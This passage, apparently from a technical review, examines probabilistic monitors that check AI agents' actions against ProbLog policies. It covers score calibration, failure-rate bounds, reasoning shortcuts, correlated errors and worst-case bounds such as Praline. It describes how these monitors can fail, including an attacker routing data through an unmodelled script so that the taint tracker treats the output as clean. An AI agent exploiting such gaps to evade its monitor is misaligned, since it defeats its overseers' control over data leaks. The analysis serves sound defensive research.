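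Such errors can change the verdict. In the earlier example of the merged file, the classifier gave the two source files 0.9 and 0.2, and ProbLog computed a risk of 0.272. With the observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, the risk is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.349. A monitor with a risk threshold of 0.3 would have let through an email it should have blocked.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every score by a constant chosen on labelled data. A constant of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.2 into 0.33, which is much closer to the observed frequencies. Temperature scaling keeps the files in the same order, so it can't help a classifier that ranks them badly. Good calibration isn't enough either. If 30% of all files contain personal data, a classifier that gives every file 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which files contain it.

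Brom tested typed decision models, a recent kind of classifier that takes a question and a list of options in plain language and returns a probability for each option. They suit policies because an operator can add a predicate by writing a sentence. The tests compared a commercial model, Jev, with an open one, Laya, mostly on short requests to voice assistants. The aim was to find a probability cut-off above which a model could decide alone and still meet a promised accuracy.

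The simple method is to choose a cut-off that reaches the target on a labelled sample. That cut-off depends partly on chance, and it missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which adds a statistical safety margin, met the target in all 190. On newly collected items, however, the methods with such a margin, including Learn then Test, failed in two of six cases.

A change in the data can undo the calibration. The cut-off that Brom calibrated for Jev in English reached the promised 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales. Cut-offs calibrated on clean text also fell short of their promised accuracy on text with ordinary typing errors. Other tests of Jev gave conflicting results. Brom cites Deußer and colleagues, who found it well calibrated on 37 data sets, and Sharma and colleagues, who found it underconfident and sensitive to wording on a synthetic benchmark. An operator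 therefore needs to test the calibration on labelled examples from the company's own files, and to repeat the test after rewording the question.

### Asking a language model

An operator without a suitable classifier can ask a language model. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, do this for a system that checks a chatbot's answers against ProbLog rules. For each predicate, a language model receives the user's request, the chatbot's answer and a description of the predicate, with an instruction to reply with the single token "True" or "False". PL-Guard reads the probabilities *q* that the model assigns to these two tokens and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

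p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.15, the predicate gets a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8. The method needs no training and very little generated text, so a policy can have many predicates.

The predicate would also get 0.8 if the model assigned 0.04 to "True", 0.01 to "False", and the other 95% to different continuations. Such low probabilities for both answers may well mean the model didn't understand the question, but rescaling hides them. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points to a more basic problem. A language model's probabilities are spread over its whole vocabulary and concern which token comes next, so they need calibration before anyone can treat them as probabilities that a statement is true.

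*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measures how far off such scores are, using about 48,700 true and false statements in eight languages. The table shows averages over the languages. The ranking column gives the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Expected calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.339 | 0.591 |
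| "True" rescaled against "False" | 0.206 | 0.694 |
| Sequence probability, rescaled | 0.129 | 0.567 |
| Contrastive score | 0.115 | 0.689 |

Rescaling, as in PL-Guard, brings the stated probability much closer to the observed frequency, but the two still differ by about 21 percentage points on average. The sequence probability has a smaller calibration error but barely separates true statements from false ones.

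Srey and colleagues devised the contrastive score. It reverses the question by comparing how probable the statement's words are after a description of a factual statement and after a description of a non-factual one. Many errors, such as a preference for common words, affect both probabilities and cancel out. But these statements test what a model remembers about the world. Finding an address in a file the model has just read is probably easier, so the table is only weak evidence about `contains_personal_data`.

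A single probability can also be ambiguous. A value of 0.5 may mean that half of all such files contain personal data, or that the model doesn't know. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares Jev's yes-or-no probabilities with its ratings on a ten-level scale, using synthetic questions whose correct probabilities are known exactly. The yes-or-no probabilities look as if an undecided share had been added to one of the two answers. An operator might want to send undecided files to a human but treat a well-founded 0.5 as an ordinary risk. A policy can't separate the two cases if both are written as `0.5::`.

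Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are uncalibrated and describe a case where this mattered. A user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The language model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the chatbot's answer contained harmful instructions. The rule for unsafe answers requires both, so ProbLog multiplied the probabilities and got 0.006. PL-Guard then recommended keeping the answer, and the chatbot explained which government office to contact.

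The multiplication was correct, but the predicates did not capture the privacy risk. The team suggests adding new ones, such as whether the record belongs to someone else and whether the user has authorisation. They also note that sending the user to the proper office is arguably safe, although the benchmark counts the request as unsafe. An operator can see from the log which number caused the error, but would have had to guess if a language model had given only a single verdict.

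### Measured failure rates

Some components give no score. A redaction tool, for example, just returns a file, so an operator can only count how often it misses something. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend running the tool on *N* files with known contents, counting the failures *k*, and using an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the observed rate *k*/*N*. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures in *N* trials would have probability α, usually 5%. For *k* < *N*, it is the 1 − α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *N* − *k*.

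| Failures | Trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 16.4% |

With two failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could easily be 6%, three times the observed rate. With 1,000 trials and the same observed rate, the upper bound on the true rate falls to 2.9%.

The last row may matter for the merged file, where the redaction tool had a failure rate of 0.1. If this rate came from 10 failures in 100 trials, a cautious operator would enter the upper bound of 0.164, and the risk would rise from 0.272 to 0.318. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would now block the email. An upper bound is cautious only for facts that make a violation more likely. For a fact that prevents a violation, such as `approved(A)`, the operator needs a lower bound.

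The bound is reliable only if the test files resemble the files the agent handles. If the test files are ordinary letters and the agent handles medical scans, the bound could be far too low. An average can also hide the fact that a tool always fails on one kind of file, if it works on almost everything else.

Moreover, a detector's failure rate is not yet the probability that a file contains personal data. Suppose a detector misses 6.2% of the files with personal data and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it doesn't flag `file1`, the probability of personal data depends on how common such files are:

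| Share of all files with personal data | Probability for an unflagged file |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 37% |

A detector that works well on a general file server may therefore be nearly useless in the personnel department. ProbLog can do this calculation if an operator writes in the detector's error rates and the share of such files, and enters the detector's output as evidence. However, someone has to measure the share of such files first.

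Solko-Breslin and colleagues explain how to obtain these probabilities but didn't measure any for their tests on agents. They generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random, so the tests show how well the monitor combines probabilities, but not whether real tools can supply good ones.

### Predicates from images

An agent that operates a computer may work from screenshots, and a robot from camera images. Their policies need predicates such as "this button confirms a payment" or "a person is in the way". For a web page, the monitor can sometimes look up in the page's code where a form sends its data, which makes the predicate exact. A robot's monitor usually has to rely on a neural network.

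Yang and colleagues introduced probabilistic logic shields for this situation. One network looks at the image and proposes a probability for each action. Another acts as a set of sensors and estimates facts such as `obstacle(front)`. ProbLog combines both with the safety rules and changes the probability of each action:

new probability = old probability × P(safe if the agent takes this action) / P(safe overall)

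In the earlier example with the ghosts, the agent goes left with probability 0.6, right with 0.2 and down with 0.2. Left is safe with probability 0.2, right with 0.9 and down with 1, so the agent is safe overall with probability 0.5. The shield changes the probabilities of the three actions to 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40, which lowers the risk of a crash from 0.5 to about 0.23. Unlike a reference monitor with a threshold, the shield still lets the agent go left, the most dangerous action, about a quarter of the time.

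The team trained the sensors in advance on 2,000 or 3,000 random images per game and then kept them fixed. They report an accuracy above 99% on 100 test images. Even with no errors in 100 trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate would be 3%.

In three simple games, agents with a probabilistic shield and these sensors committed 51% fewer violations than agents without a shield, and 24.5% fewer than agents with a deterministic shield, which rounded every sensor reading to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding is harmful, but the advantage over the deterministic shield was 25.7% when all the agents had perfect sensors and there was nothing to round. So most of the advantage probably came from training, because an agent with the probabilistic shield also learns from actions it didn't take.

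A different weakness appeared in the racing game, where the deterministic shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors reported where the grass was but not how fast the car was sliding towards it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Probabilities can't make up for a missing predicate, such as the car's sliding speed, because they only express doubt about the predicates that are included.

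### Learning predicates through the rules

All the methods so far need labels for the predicate itself. A company may instead have thousands of past emails that reviewers approved or rejected, but no record of which files contained personal data. DeepProbLog can use these verdicts to train a network for `contains_personal_data` through the rules. A network used this way is called a neural predicate.

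*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) shows this working on a toy traffic light. Two images of handwritten digits stand for the red and green lights, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The rule is that the two lights must not both be on. Two networks, one for each light, were trained on 3,200 pairs of images, each labelled only as obeying or breaking the rule. They learned to recognise the individual digits almost perfectly. A pair that breaks the rule must consist of two 1s, so the networks learned what a 1 looks like from these pairs and then learned to recognise a 0 from the others.

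The method can also fail without any visible sign. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that the label indicated whether the two digits differed. The system learned to predict the label in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. This swap does not change whether two digits differ, so both readings fit the labels equally well.

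A reasoning shortcut occurs when the system learns the wrong meaning for its predicates, yet the rules still give the right label for every training example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules.

Agent policies can easily have such symmetries. Suppose a company forbids sending either personal data or trade secrets to outsiders, and trains a predicate for each from reviewers' verdicts. The networks could swap the two predicates without changing any verdict. If they do, and the company later permits the agent to send personal data to its payroll provider, the agent will send trade secrets there. Marra and colleagues give a similar example of a car that learns to treat pedestrians as red lights, since it must stop for both. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the predicates in an emergency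 vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights.

Testing the verdicts can't reveal a shortcut, since the verdicts are right. The operator has to test the predicates on labelled files.

### Does assuming independence make this worse?

Neural predicates usually produce separate probabilities, which the program treats as independent given the input. Researchers disagree about whether this does harm during training.

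van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, began the dispute with the traffic light. Suppose training only rewards a network for obeying the rule that red and green are never on together. With independent predicates, the probability of obeying it is 1 − P(red) × P(green). This reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0. The network therefore has to become certain that a particular light is off, even if it has no evidence about which one. It can't express "one of them is on, and I don't know which", because 0.5 for each light would give a probability of 0.25 that both are on.

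Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that the problem lies in the training data. The 2024 argument uses only examples that obey the rule. When they left out the pairs that break it, the networks indeed concluded that both lights were always off. With those pairs included, the same independent networks learned the digits correctly. They also point out that independent facts don't limit what DeepProbLog can express, since a program can create dependence by using a fact twice:

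```
0.5::red_is_on.
on(red)   :- red_is_on.
on(green) :- not red_is_on.
```

Here exactly one light is on, with equal probability for each.

Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) reply that the traffic light is too easy an example, because its labels rule out any shortcut. The label "different" does not. Given a 0 and a 1, a system that recognised its own ignorance would assign 0.5 to each order of the digits. Independent predicates with probability 0.5 would instead assign 0.25 to each of the four combinations, and the system could no longer predict the label. To predict it, the system has to commit to one order, and it will be confident even if that order is wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent predicates can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only in rare cases. They grant that extra facts like the one above can restore the missing dependence, but note that the programs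 in common benchmarks don't include them.

Dropping independence has drawbacks too. The team trained a network that assigned one probability to each pair of digits, with a training objective that spread probability over every pair consistent with the label. On the task with the shortcut, its calibration error for the digits was 7 percentage points, compared with 55 for the independent network. But on the traffic light, it identified the digits correctly only 76% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the independent network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) adds that systems rely on independence for fast inference.

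Assuming independence doesn't cause shortcuts, and it does no harm in these experiments when the labels are informative. But when the labels don't settle what the predicates mean, the assumption prevents the system from representing its uncertainty. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice and mention Markov logic as one of several ways to model dependent predicates. *Moose* (2026) describes another remedy, which trains several networks to learn different shortcuts so that disagreement between them reveals the uncertainty.

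Most operators can avoid the dispute by labelling the predicate directly, which van Krieken and colleagues (2025) consider the most reliable remedy, though a costly one. In three of the four further domains Brom tested, Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to do about as well as Jev, and in the fourth it never did. For a predicate like "contains personal data", which a clerk can judge in a minute, labelling a few hundred examples seems little work to avoid a swapped predicate.

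### What does a command do to the data?

Once the monitor has a probability for `file1`, it must track the data when the agent copies, combines or rewrites the file. This is also grounding, because a predicate such as `depends_on(file2, file1)` has to match what a command did.

For their tests on shell commands, Solko-Breslin and colleagues assigned each command one of five effects:

| Effect | When the output is sensitive |
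|---|---|
| Propagate | if the input is |
| Merge | if any input is |
| Declassify | if the input is and the redaction fails |
| Create clean | never |
| Create tainted | always |

In their simplest uses, `cp` propagates sensitivity from one file to another and `touch` creates a clean file. `xargs` is harder to model because it builds and runs other commands from text it receives. If an agent pipes a list of file names into `xargs cp`, the files it copies depend on what the list contains at the time. The team modelled such commands by hand and considers this difficult in practice.

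A script that the agent has just written is harder still, since no one could have modelled it in advance. It may read ten files, send one of them over the network and write an innocent-looking summary. If there is no rule for the script's effects, the closed-world assumption implies that no data flows through it, so its output counts as clean with probability 1. An attacker who knows about this gap can route data through such a script.

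The safe default is to assume that everything the script read flowed into everything it wrote, as Tether does for shell programs. This requires only a record of the files the script opened, which the operating system can supply. But it would also label the word count of a salary file as sensitive, and after a few such steps most of the agent's files may carry the label.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that future systems could model scripts automatically as agents write them, and include uncertainty about these models in the calculation. A language model might read a script and estimate a probability of 0.05 that salaries reach the summary:

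```
0.05::depends_on(summary, salaries).
```

That number would need testing like any other, but testing it would be harder because each script is new and the operator has no record of how often similar estimates were right.

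## What happens when the errors are not independent?

A ProbLog program can give a wrong answer even if every probability in it is right, because ProbLog treats facts as independent unless the program relates them. Suppose a redaction tool fails on one file in ten, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the program has a separate fact for each run, ProbLog multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 and gives a probability of 0.01 that both runs fail. But if the tool fails because it doesn't recognise Norwegian phone numbers, it will miss them the second time too, so the probability that both runs fail is still 0.1.

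More generally, if each run fails with probability p, assuming independence gives p² as the probability that both fail, when the true probability may be p. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use this case to argue that the independence assumption is unsafe for enforcing policies. An operator could avoid this mistake by using one `redact_fail` fact for both runs. Choosing the right facts is harder when two different components share only some of their mistakes.

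### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

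Suppose a monitor uses two detectors that each miss 8% of the files with personal data. If their errors are independent, both miss a file with probability 0.08², or 0.0064. With a correlation of 0.56, the probability is 0.08² + (0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.048.

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a lower average correlation of 0.21, but Hossain and colleagues calculate that the ten provided only as much statistical information as about 3.5 independent judges. A leading model and a small one shared far fewer errors (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

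Using models from different suppliers may not make their errors much less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but in tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. Comparing two answers is a different task from finding personal data, so the exact figures may not apply here. Still, an operator has little reason to assume that two good detectors fail independently.

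### The worst case

Even if nobody knows how two facts are related, their separate probabilities limit how likely they are in combination. The probability that both are true can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and the probability that at least one is true can't exceed their sum. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds, and *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) cites work on them by George Boole from 1854 and Maurice Fréchet from 1935.

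*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits for two facts with probabilities p and q. The facts are positively correlated if each makes the other more likely, and negatively correlated if each makes the other less likely.

| Relation | Both are true | At least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | pq | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) |
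| Positive | pq to min(p, q) | max(p, q) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) |
| Negative | max(0, p + q − 1) to pq | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) to min(1, p + q) |
| Unknown | max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q) | max(p, q) to min(1, p + q) |

The last row gives the worst case for the merged file, whose risk was 0.272 under independence. File `a` is sensitive with probability 0.9, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The probability of both is at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, compared with 0.09 under independence. File `b` is sensitive with probability 0.2, so the merged file is sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

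A distribution that reaches this limit needs only four possible worlds:

| `a` sensitive | `b` sensitive | Redaction fails | Probability | Merged file sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.2 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.1 | no |

Adding up the rows shows that each fact has the right probability. The redaction fails only in worlds where `a` is sensitive and `b` is not, so every failure adds to the probability that the merged file is sensitive.

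Suppose the operator blocks any call with a risk of 30% or more. A monitor that assumes independence allows the email, and one that assumes the worst case blocks it. The true risk could be anything from 20% to 30%, depending on how the facts are related.

Assuming independence can understate the risk, by an amount that depends on the rules. In *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) prove that the worst-case probability of at least one event is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the probability under independence. The two are much closer if all the probabilities are small. For example, if five files are each sensitive with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.05 in the worst case and 0.049 under independence.

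When several things must go wrong together, there is no limit to how far assuming independence can underestimate the risk. Suppose a leak requires five safeguards to fail, each with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.00001. If the safeguards always fail together because they share a cause, it is 0.1, or 10,000 times as high. The assumption is therefore most dangerous where an operator relies on several layers of protection.

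### A bound for a whole run

Applying Fréchet bounds one step at a time can greatly overstate the risk. In the earlier taint example, a summary and some notes came from one document that was untrusted with probability 0.3, and an email used both. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.6, although the email is tainted only if that document is untrusted. A good bound has to account for the whole run.

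Solko-Breslin and colleagues first turn the run into a derivation graph, which connects each fact to the facts it was derived from. Every command has one of the five effects described earlier: propagate, merge, declassify, create clean or create tainted. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, each effect becomes an equation. The file example, with one more copy at the end, looks like this:

```
redacted = a × fail
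merged   = redacted + b − redacted × b
result   = merged
```

If a command merges three files, the method merges two of them first and then adds the third, so no equation involves more than two earlier facts.

The next step is to solve a linear program, which means maximising a sum under linear constraints. Each unknown is the probability of one combination of true and false values. Combinations that break an equation get probability 0. The remaining probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with the stated probability of each input, which can also be a range such as 0.05 to 0.1. The solution gives the highest possible probability of `result`, which is 0.3 in this example.

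This answer is exact but expensive. Six facts have 64 combinations, and 30 facts have more than a billion.

The team's main contribution is a cheaper calculation that keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For 30 facts, that takes 465 numbers. Because no equation involves more than two earlier facts, these numbers are enough to state what each equation implies on average:

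P(merged) = P(redacted) + P(b) − P(redacted and b)

The table of numbers must also be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative variance. For example, three facts cannot all be perfectly opposed to one another. Maximising a probability under such constraints is semidefinite programming, which standard solvers can do in polynomial time.

The result is never below the true worst case, because every real distribution produces a table that satisfies the constraints, and the search covers all such tables. The search also includes some tables that no distribution could produce. These can only raise the maximum, so the bound may be higher than necessary but is still safe.

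How cautious the bound is depends on the constraints. The paper's listed constraints alone would give a bound of about 0.498 in the file example. They permit a table in which the probability that `a` is sensitive and the redaction also fails is 0.18, although the redaction fails with probability only 0.1. Adding the Fréchet bounds for each pair brings the answer back to 0.3. Every real distribution obeys the Fréchet bounds, so the result would still be safe. The paper's test results are so close to the exact worst case that its software presumably includes similar constraints.

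If an operator knows that two facts are independent, or knows the direction of their correlation, the method can add this as a constraint on the pair.

### How accurate was the bound?

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, with 197 runs of shell commands from Intercode and 377 runs with various tools from ATBench. For each run, the monitor had to decide whether to block an attempt to share data.

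The experiments compared the semidefinite bound with three alternatives. Praline, built by Wang and colleagues, also computes worst-case bounds, but it often hit the 15-second time limit and returned a loose bound. A Monte Carlo method estimated the risk from 10,000 random samples, assuming that the errors were independent. A deterministic monitor rounded each probability to true or false, using whichever of nine cut-offs worked best overall.

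Security is the percentage of violations that the monitor blocked (recall), and utility is the percentage of blocked calls that were violations (precision). Each cell gives utility first and then security:

| Runs | Method | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode | Semidefinite bound | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Intercode | Praline | 97.9 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 | 97.1 / 100 |
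| Intercode | Independence | 100 / 60.0 | 100 / 70.2 | 100 / 63.6 |
| Intercode | Deterministic | 98.6 / 71.6 | 100 / 70.2 | 96.9 / 93.9 |
| ATBench | Semidefinite bound | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 100 |
| ATBench | Praline | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 |
| ATBench | Independence | 100 / 88.4 | 100 / 91.9 | 100 / 78.7 |
| ATBench | Deterministic | 100 / 83.5 | 100 / 95.0 | 94.9 / 96.5 |

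Six more tasks involved side channels, in which cryptographic software reveals secrets through physical effects such as its power use. The semidefinite bound and Praline scored 100% on both measures at all three thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, security was 81% when independence was assumed and 14.3% with the deterministic monitor.

These figures are less impressive than they look because of how the team defined a violation. A call to share data counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was over the threshold, whether or not anything sensitive would have leaked. Any method that never underestimates the worst case therefore automatically gets 100% for security. The 60% for independence means that a monitor assuming independence blocked 60% of the calls that a worst-case monitor would block. If the facts really were independent, the other 40% would have been within the operator's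 limit. The test shows that the semidefinite bound closely approximates the worst case, but it doesn't show that assuming the worst case prevents more leaks.

Part of the gap comes from how the two methods use the ranges that the classifiers supplied. The Monte Carlo method picked random values within each range, while the worst case uses the top. In a later test on Intercode without known correlations, the team had the Monte Carlo method use the top as well, and its security rose to 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% at the three thresholds. The independence assumption therefore seems to account for much less of the gap than the table suggests.

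Besides the randomly generated probabilities, two other choices limit how much we can learn about real agents from the test. The Intercode runs didn't share any data, so the team added a step at the end of each that sent the final output. The team also left out agent runs with more than 12 input facts and rules combined, because computing the exact answer would have taken too long. A coding agent can easily exceed 12 in a few minutes, and the bound may be looser on larger graphs.

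### When independence overstates the risk

Correlation can also make an action safer than it would be if the errors were independent. In the earlier example, a call depends on ten messages, each confidential with probability 0.1. If the messages are independent, the probability that at least one is confidential is about 0.65. But if all ten mention the same project, and the only doubt is whether that project is confidential, then either all of them are confidential or none are, and the probability is 0.1. In the worst case, exactly one of them is always confidential, and the probability is 1.

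Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on Intercode by treating the sensitivities of all input files as positively correlated and the redactions as independent. At a threshold of 0.2, assuming full independence reduced utility to 60.6%, so about four in ten blocked calls should have gone through. The semidefinite bound, which used the known correlations, kept utility at 98.2%. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, utility was 83.3% and 85.3% under the independence assumption, and 100% with the semidefinite bound.

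The size of this advantage is hard to interpret. The method counts two facts as positively correlated if they are true together at least as often as they would be if they were independent. Independent facts meet this condition, so the condition alone can't lower the worst case below the figure for independent facts. The test must have used a stronger assumption, such as that the files are nearly always sensitive together. An operator would need good evidence for such an assumption before building it into a monitor.

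Without such evidence, worst-case bounds become less useful as a run gets longer. The team acknowledges that the bounds can approach 1 when an agent merges many files, even if each file carries little risk. If each of 50 files has a 0.02 probability of being sensitive, the bound for the merged file is 1. A monitor would then block every attempt to send that file, whatever threshold the operator chose.

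Assuming independence gives a risk of 0.64 for the 50 files, which is also too high for most purposes. If the operator blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more, the worst-case monitor starts blocking at 15 files and the one that assumes independence at 18. To let longer runs through, the operator needs better classifiers or knowledge of how the files are related.

### Can ProbLog model the correlation?

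A defender of ProbLog can reply that a program can relate two errors by using one fact twice, as in the traffic-light example. Here, that fact would be a common cause of both errors. *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (2011) notes that independent choices are enough to represent any distribution that a Bayesian network can represent. (A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, with a probability for each case.)

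For the tool that runs twice, an operator could separate files that the tool can't read from occasional slips:

```
0.08::unreadable(F)   :- file(F).
0.0217::slip(F, Run)  :- redaction(F, Run).

fails(F, Run) :- redaction(F, Run), unreadable(F).
fails(F, Run) :- slip(F, Run).
```

Each run still fails with probability 0.1, but the probability that both fail rises from 0.01 to 0.080. So ProbLog can express the correlation.

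It is hard to know whether 0.08 is right. If only 2% of files are unreadable and slips are more common, each run can still fail with probability 0.1, but the probability that both fail is 0.027. Running the tool once on each file can't distinguish these cases, so the operator has to run it twice on the same files and count how often both runs fail.

That is easy for one tool, but an agent's run may involve many classifiers and files. Twenty facts have 190 pairs, and even the probabilities of all the pairs don't determine how often three facts are true together. Even a small Bayesian network about a burglar alarm, in a tutorial from KU Leuven, needs such numbers. For example, it includes a probability of 0.9 that a burglary and an earthquake together set off the alarm.

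Wang and colleagues give an example of what can happen when an author knows only some of these numbers. Three links in a network each exist with probability 0.6. If the first exists, the second exists with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.83. They wrote two ProbLog programs that match all these probabilities and used each to compute the probability that the first two links exist and the third doesn't. One program gave 0.096 and the other 0.101. Any answer from 0 to 0.102 is consistent with the stated probabilities, but ProbLog returns a single figure and doesn't indicate that the author had to guess.

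### Using partial knowledge

Several earlier languages return a range of probabilities when the dependence is unknown. *On A Theory of Probabilistic Deductive Databases* (Lakshmanan and Sadri) lets the programmer choose how to combine facts, for example by assuming independence, positive correlation or nothing about their dependence. *A Credal Extension of Independent Choice Logic* (Antonucci and Facchini, 2018) considers every distribution that agrees with the probabilistic facts. Praline goes further by letting the programmer state any conditional probabilities that are known.

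In Praline, a vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an operator adds one line to the file example:

```
0.1::redact_fail | sensitive(a).
```

This line sets the probability that the redaction fails to 0.1 if `a` is sensitive. The probability that `a` is sensitive and the redaction fails is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the worst case for the merged file falls from 0.3 to 0.29. The monitor with the 30% threshold would now allow the email. An operator who measured the tool's failure rate on sensitive files already has the 0.1 figure, so adding the line requires no new measurement.

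However, Praline returns 0.29 only if the operator also declares that `b` may be correlated with the other two facts. Praline puts facts into correlation classes and treats different classes as independent. If the operator doesn't declare any classes, it groups only facts connected by the stated conditional probabilities. Here it would treat `b` as independent and return 0.272. Forgetting a declaration can therefore make the result too low, whereas Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for any dependence that the operator hasn't ruled out.

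Within each class, Praline creates an unknown for every combination of true and false facts, much like the linear program above. The stated probabilities become constraints, and a solver finds the lowest and highest possible probability of the conclusion. A class of three facts needs eight unknowns, but some classes in the tests had hundreds of facts, far too many for this approach.

For larger programs, Praline therefore starts with rough bounds and tightens them. It first determines, where it can, whether pairs of facts are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent, then applies the limits in the table above to each derivation. In the team's main example, a conclusion has two possible derivations with probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.29, so its probability is at most their sum, 0.54. Praline shows that the derivations are positively correlated, which lowers the limit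 to 0.467.

The remaining step removes values that can't occur. Praline uses a solver to check whether any permitted distribution gives a probability in a thin slice at the edge of the range. If none does, it discards the slice and tries the next. It continues until both ends are within a chosen distance of the exact bounds. In the example, the starting range is 0.288 to 0.467 and the exact range is 0.34 to 0.42.

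Wang and colleagues tested Praline on 19 programs that look for side channels and 11 Bayesian networks, with a permitted error of 0.01. For the 12 programs with exact bounds available, Praline's bounds differed from the exact ones by less than 0.002 on average. Across all 30, it guaranteed the permitted error for at least 73% of about 97,000 conclusions. When a class is too large, Praline may return a wider range, but the range still contains the true probability if the inputs are correct.

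Knowing how two events are correlated can greatly change a probability estimate. In an invented medical example, Wang and colleagues give a patient with chest pain a 0.03 probability of an abnormal heart trace and a 0.02 probability of a high level of a certain protein. If the two are independent, the patient has both with probability 0.0006. If 90% of patients with chest pain and a high protein level also have an abnormal trace, the probability is 0.018, or 30 times as high. With this information, the estimated risk of heart disease rises from 0.07% to between 1.5% and 2.1%.

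For the side-channel programs, the team estimated such conditional probabilities by counting how often conditions occurred together in existing code. An agent's operator could do the same with labelled files, for example by counting how often two detectors miss the same file. Since each detector misses only a few files, this takes many more labelled files than measuring each detector separately. If two detectors each miss 8% of sensitive files independently, a sample of 1,000 sensitive files would contain only about six that both miss.

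## What does a limit on the probability of violation guarantee?

Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, the monitor makes safe assumptions about how they are related, and the operator sets a risk threshold of 2%. Then, of many allowed calls with a calculated risk of 2%, up to about one in fifty will break the policy. Like calibration, this limit applies to groups of calls. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a probabilistic guarantee applies to a population of inputs, even when the check gives a yes-or-no verdict on each one.

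### Where should the threshold go?

A monitor might apply its threshold to the final risk instead of rounding each fact first, because the two methods can give different decisions. In the earlier example, two messages were confidential with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. With a limit of 0.5, rounding treats both messages as not confidential, so the monitor allows the call. If the probabilities are independent, the risk that at least one message is confidential is 0.5875, so a monitor that checks the final risk blocks the call.

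Without the independence assumption, the combined risk can be anything from 0.45 to 0.70. It is 0.45 if the second message is confidential only when the first one is, perhaps because both use the same code name. A monitor that accounted for this dependence would allow the call. Applying the threshold only at the end preserves the information in the probabilities, but the verdict still depends on how the facts are related.

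Rounding early can also block too much. Suppose a policy denies calls that are both untrusted and secret, and each condition has a probability of 0.6. Rounding makes both conditions true, so the monitor blocks the call, even though the probability of a violation is only 0.36 if the conditions are independent. A cut-off on each fact tends to be too lax when any one of several facts is enough for a violation, and too strict when several must hold together.

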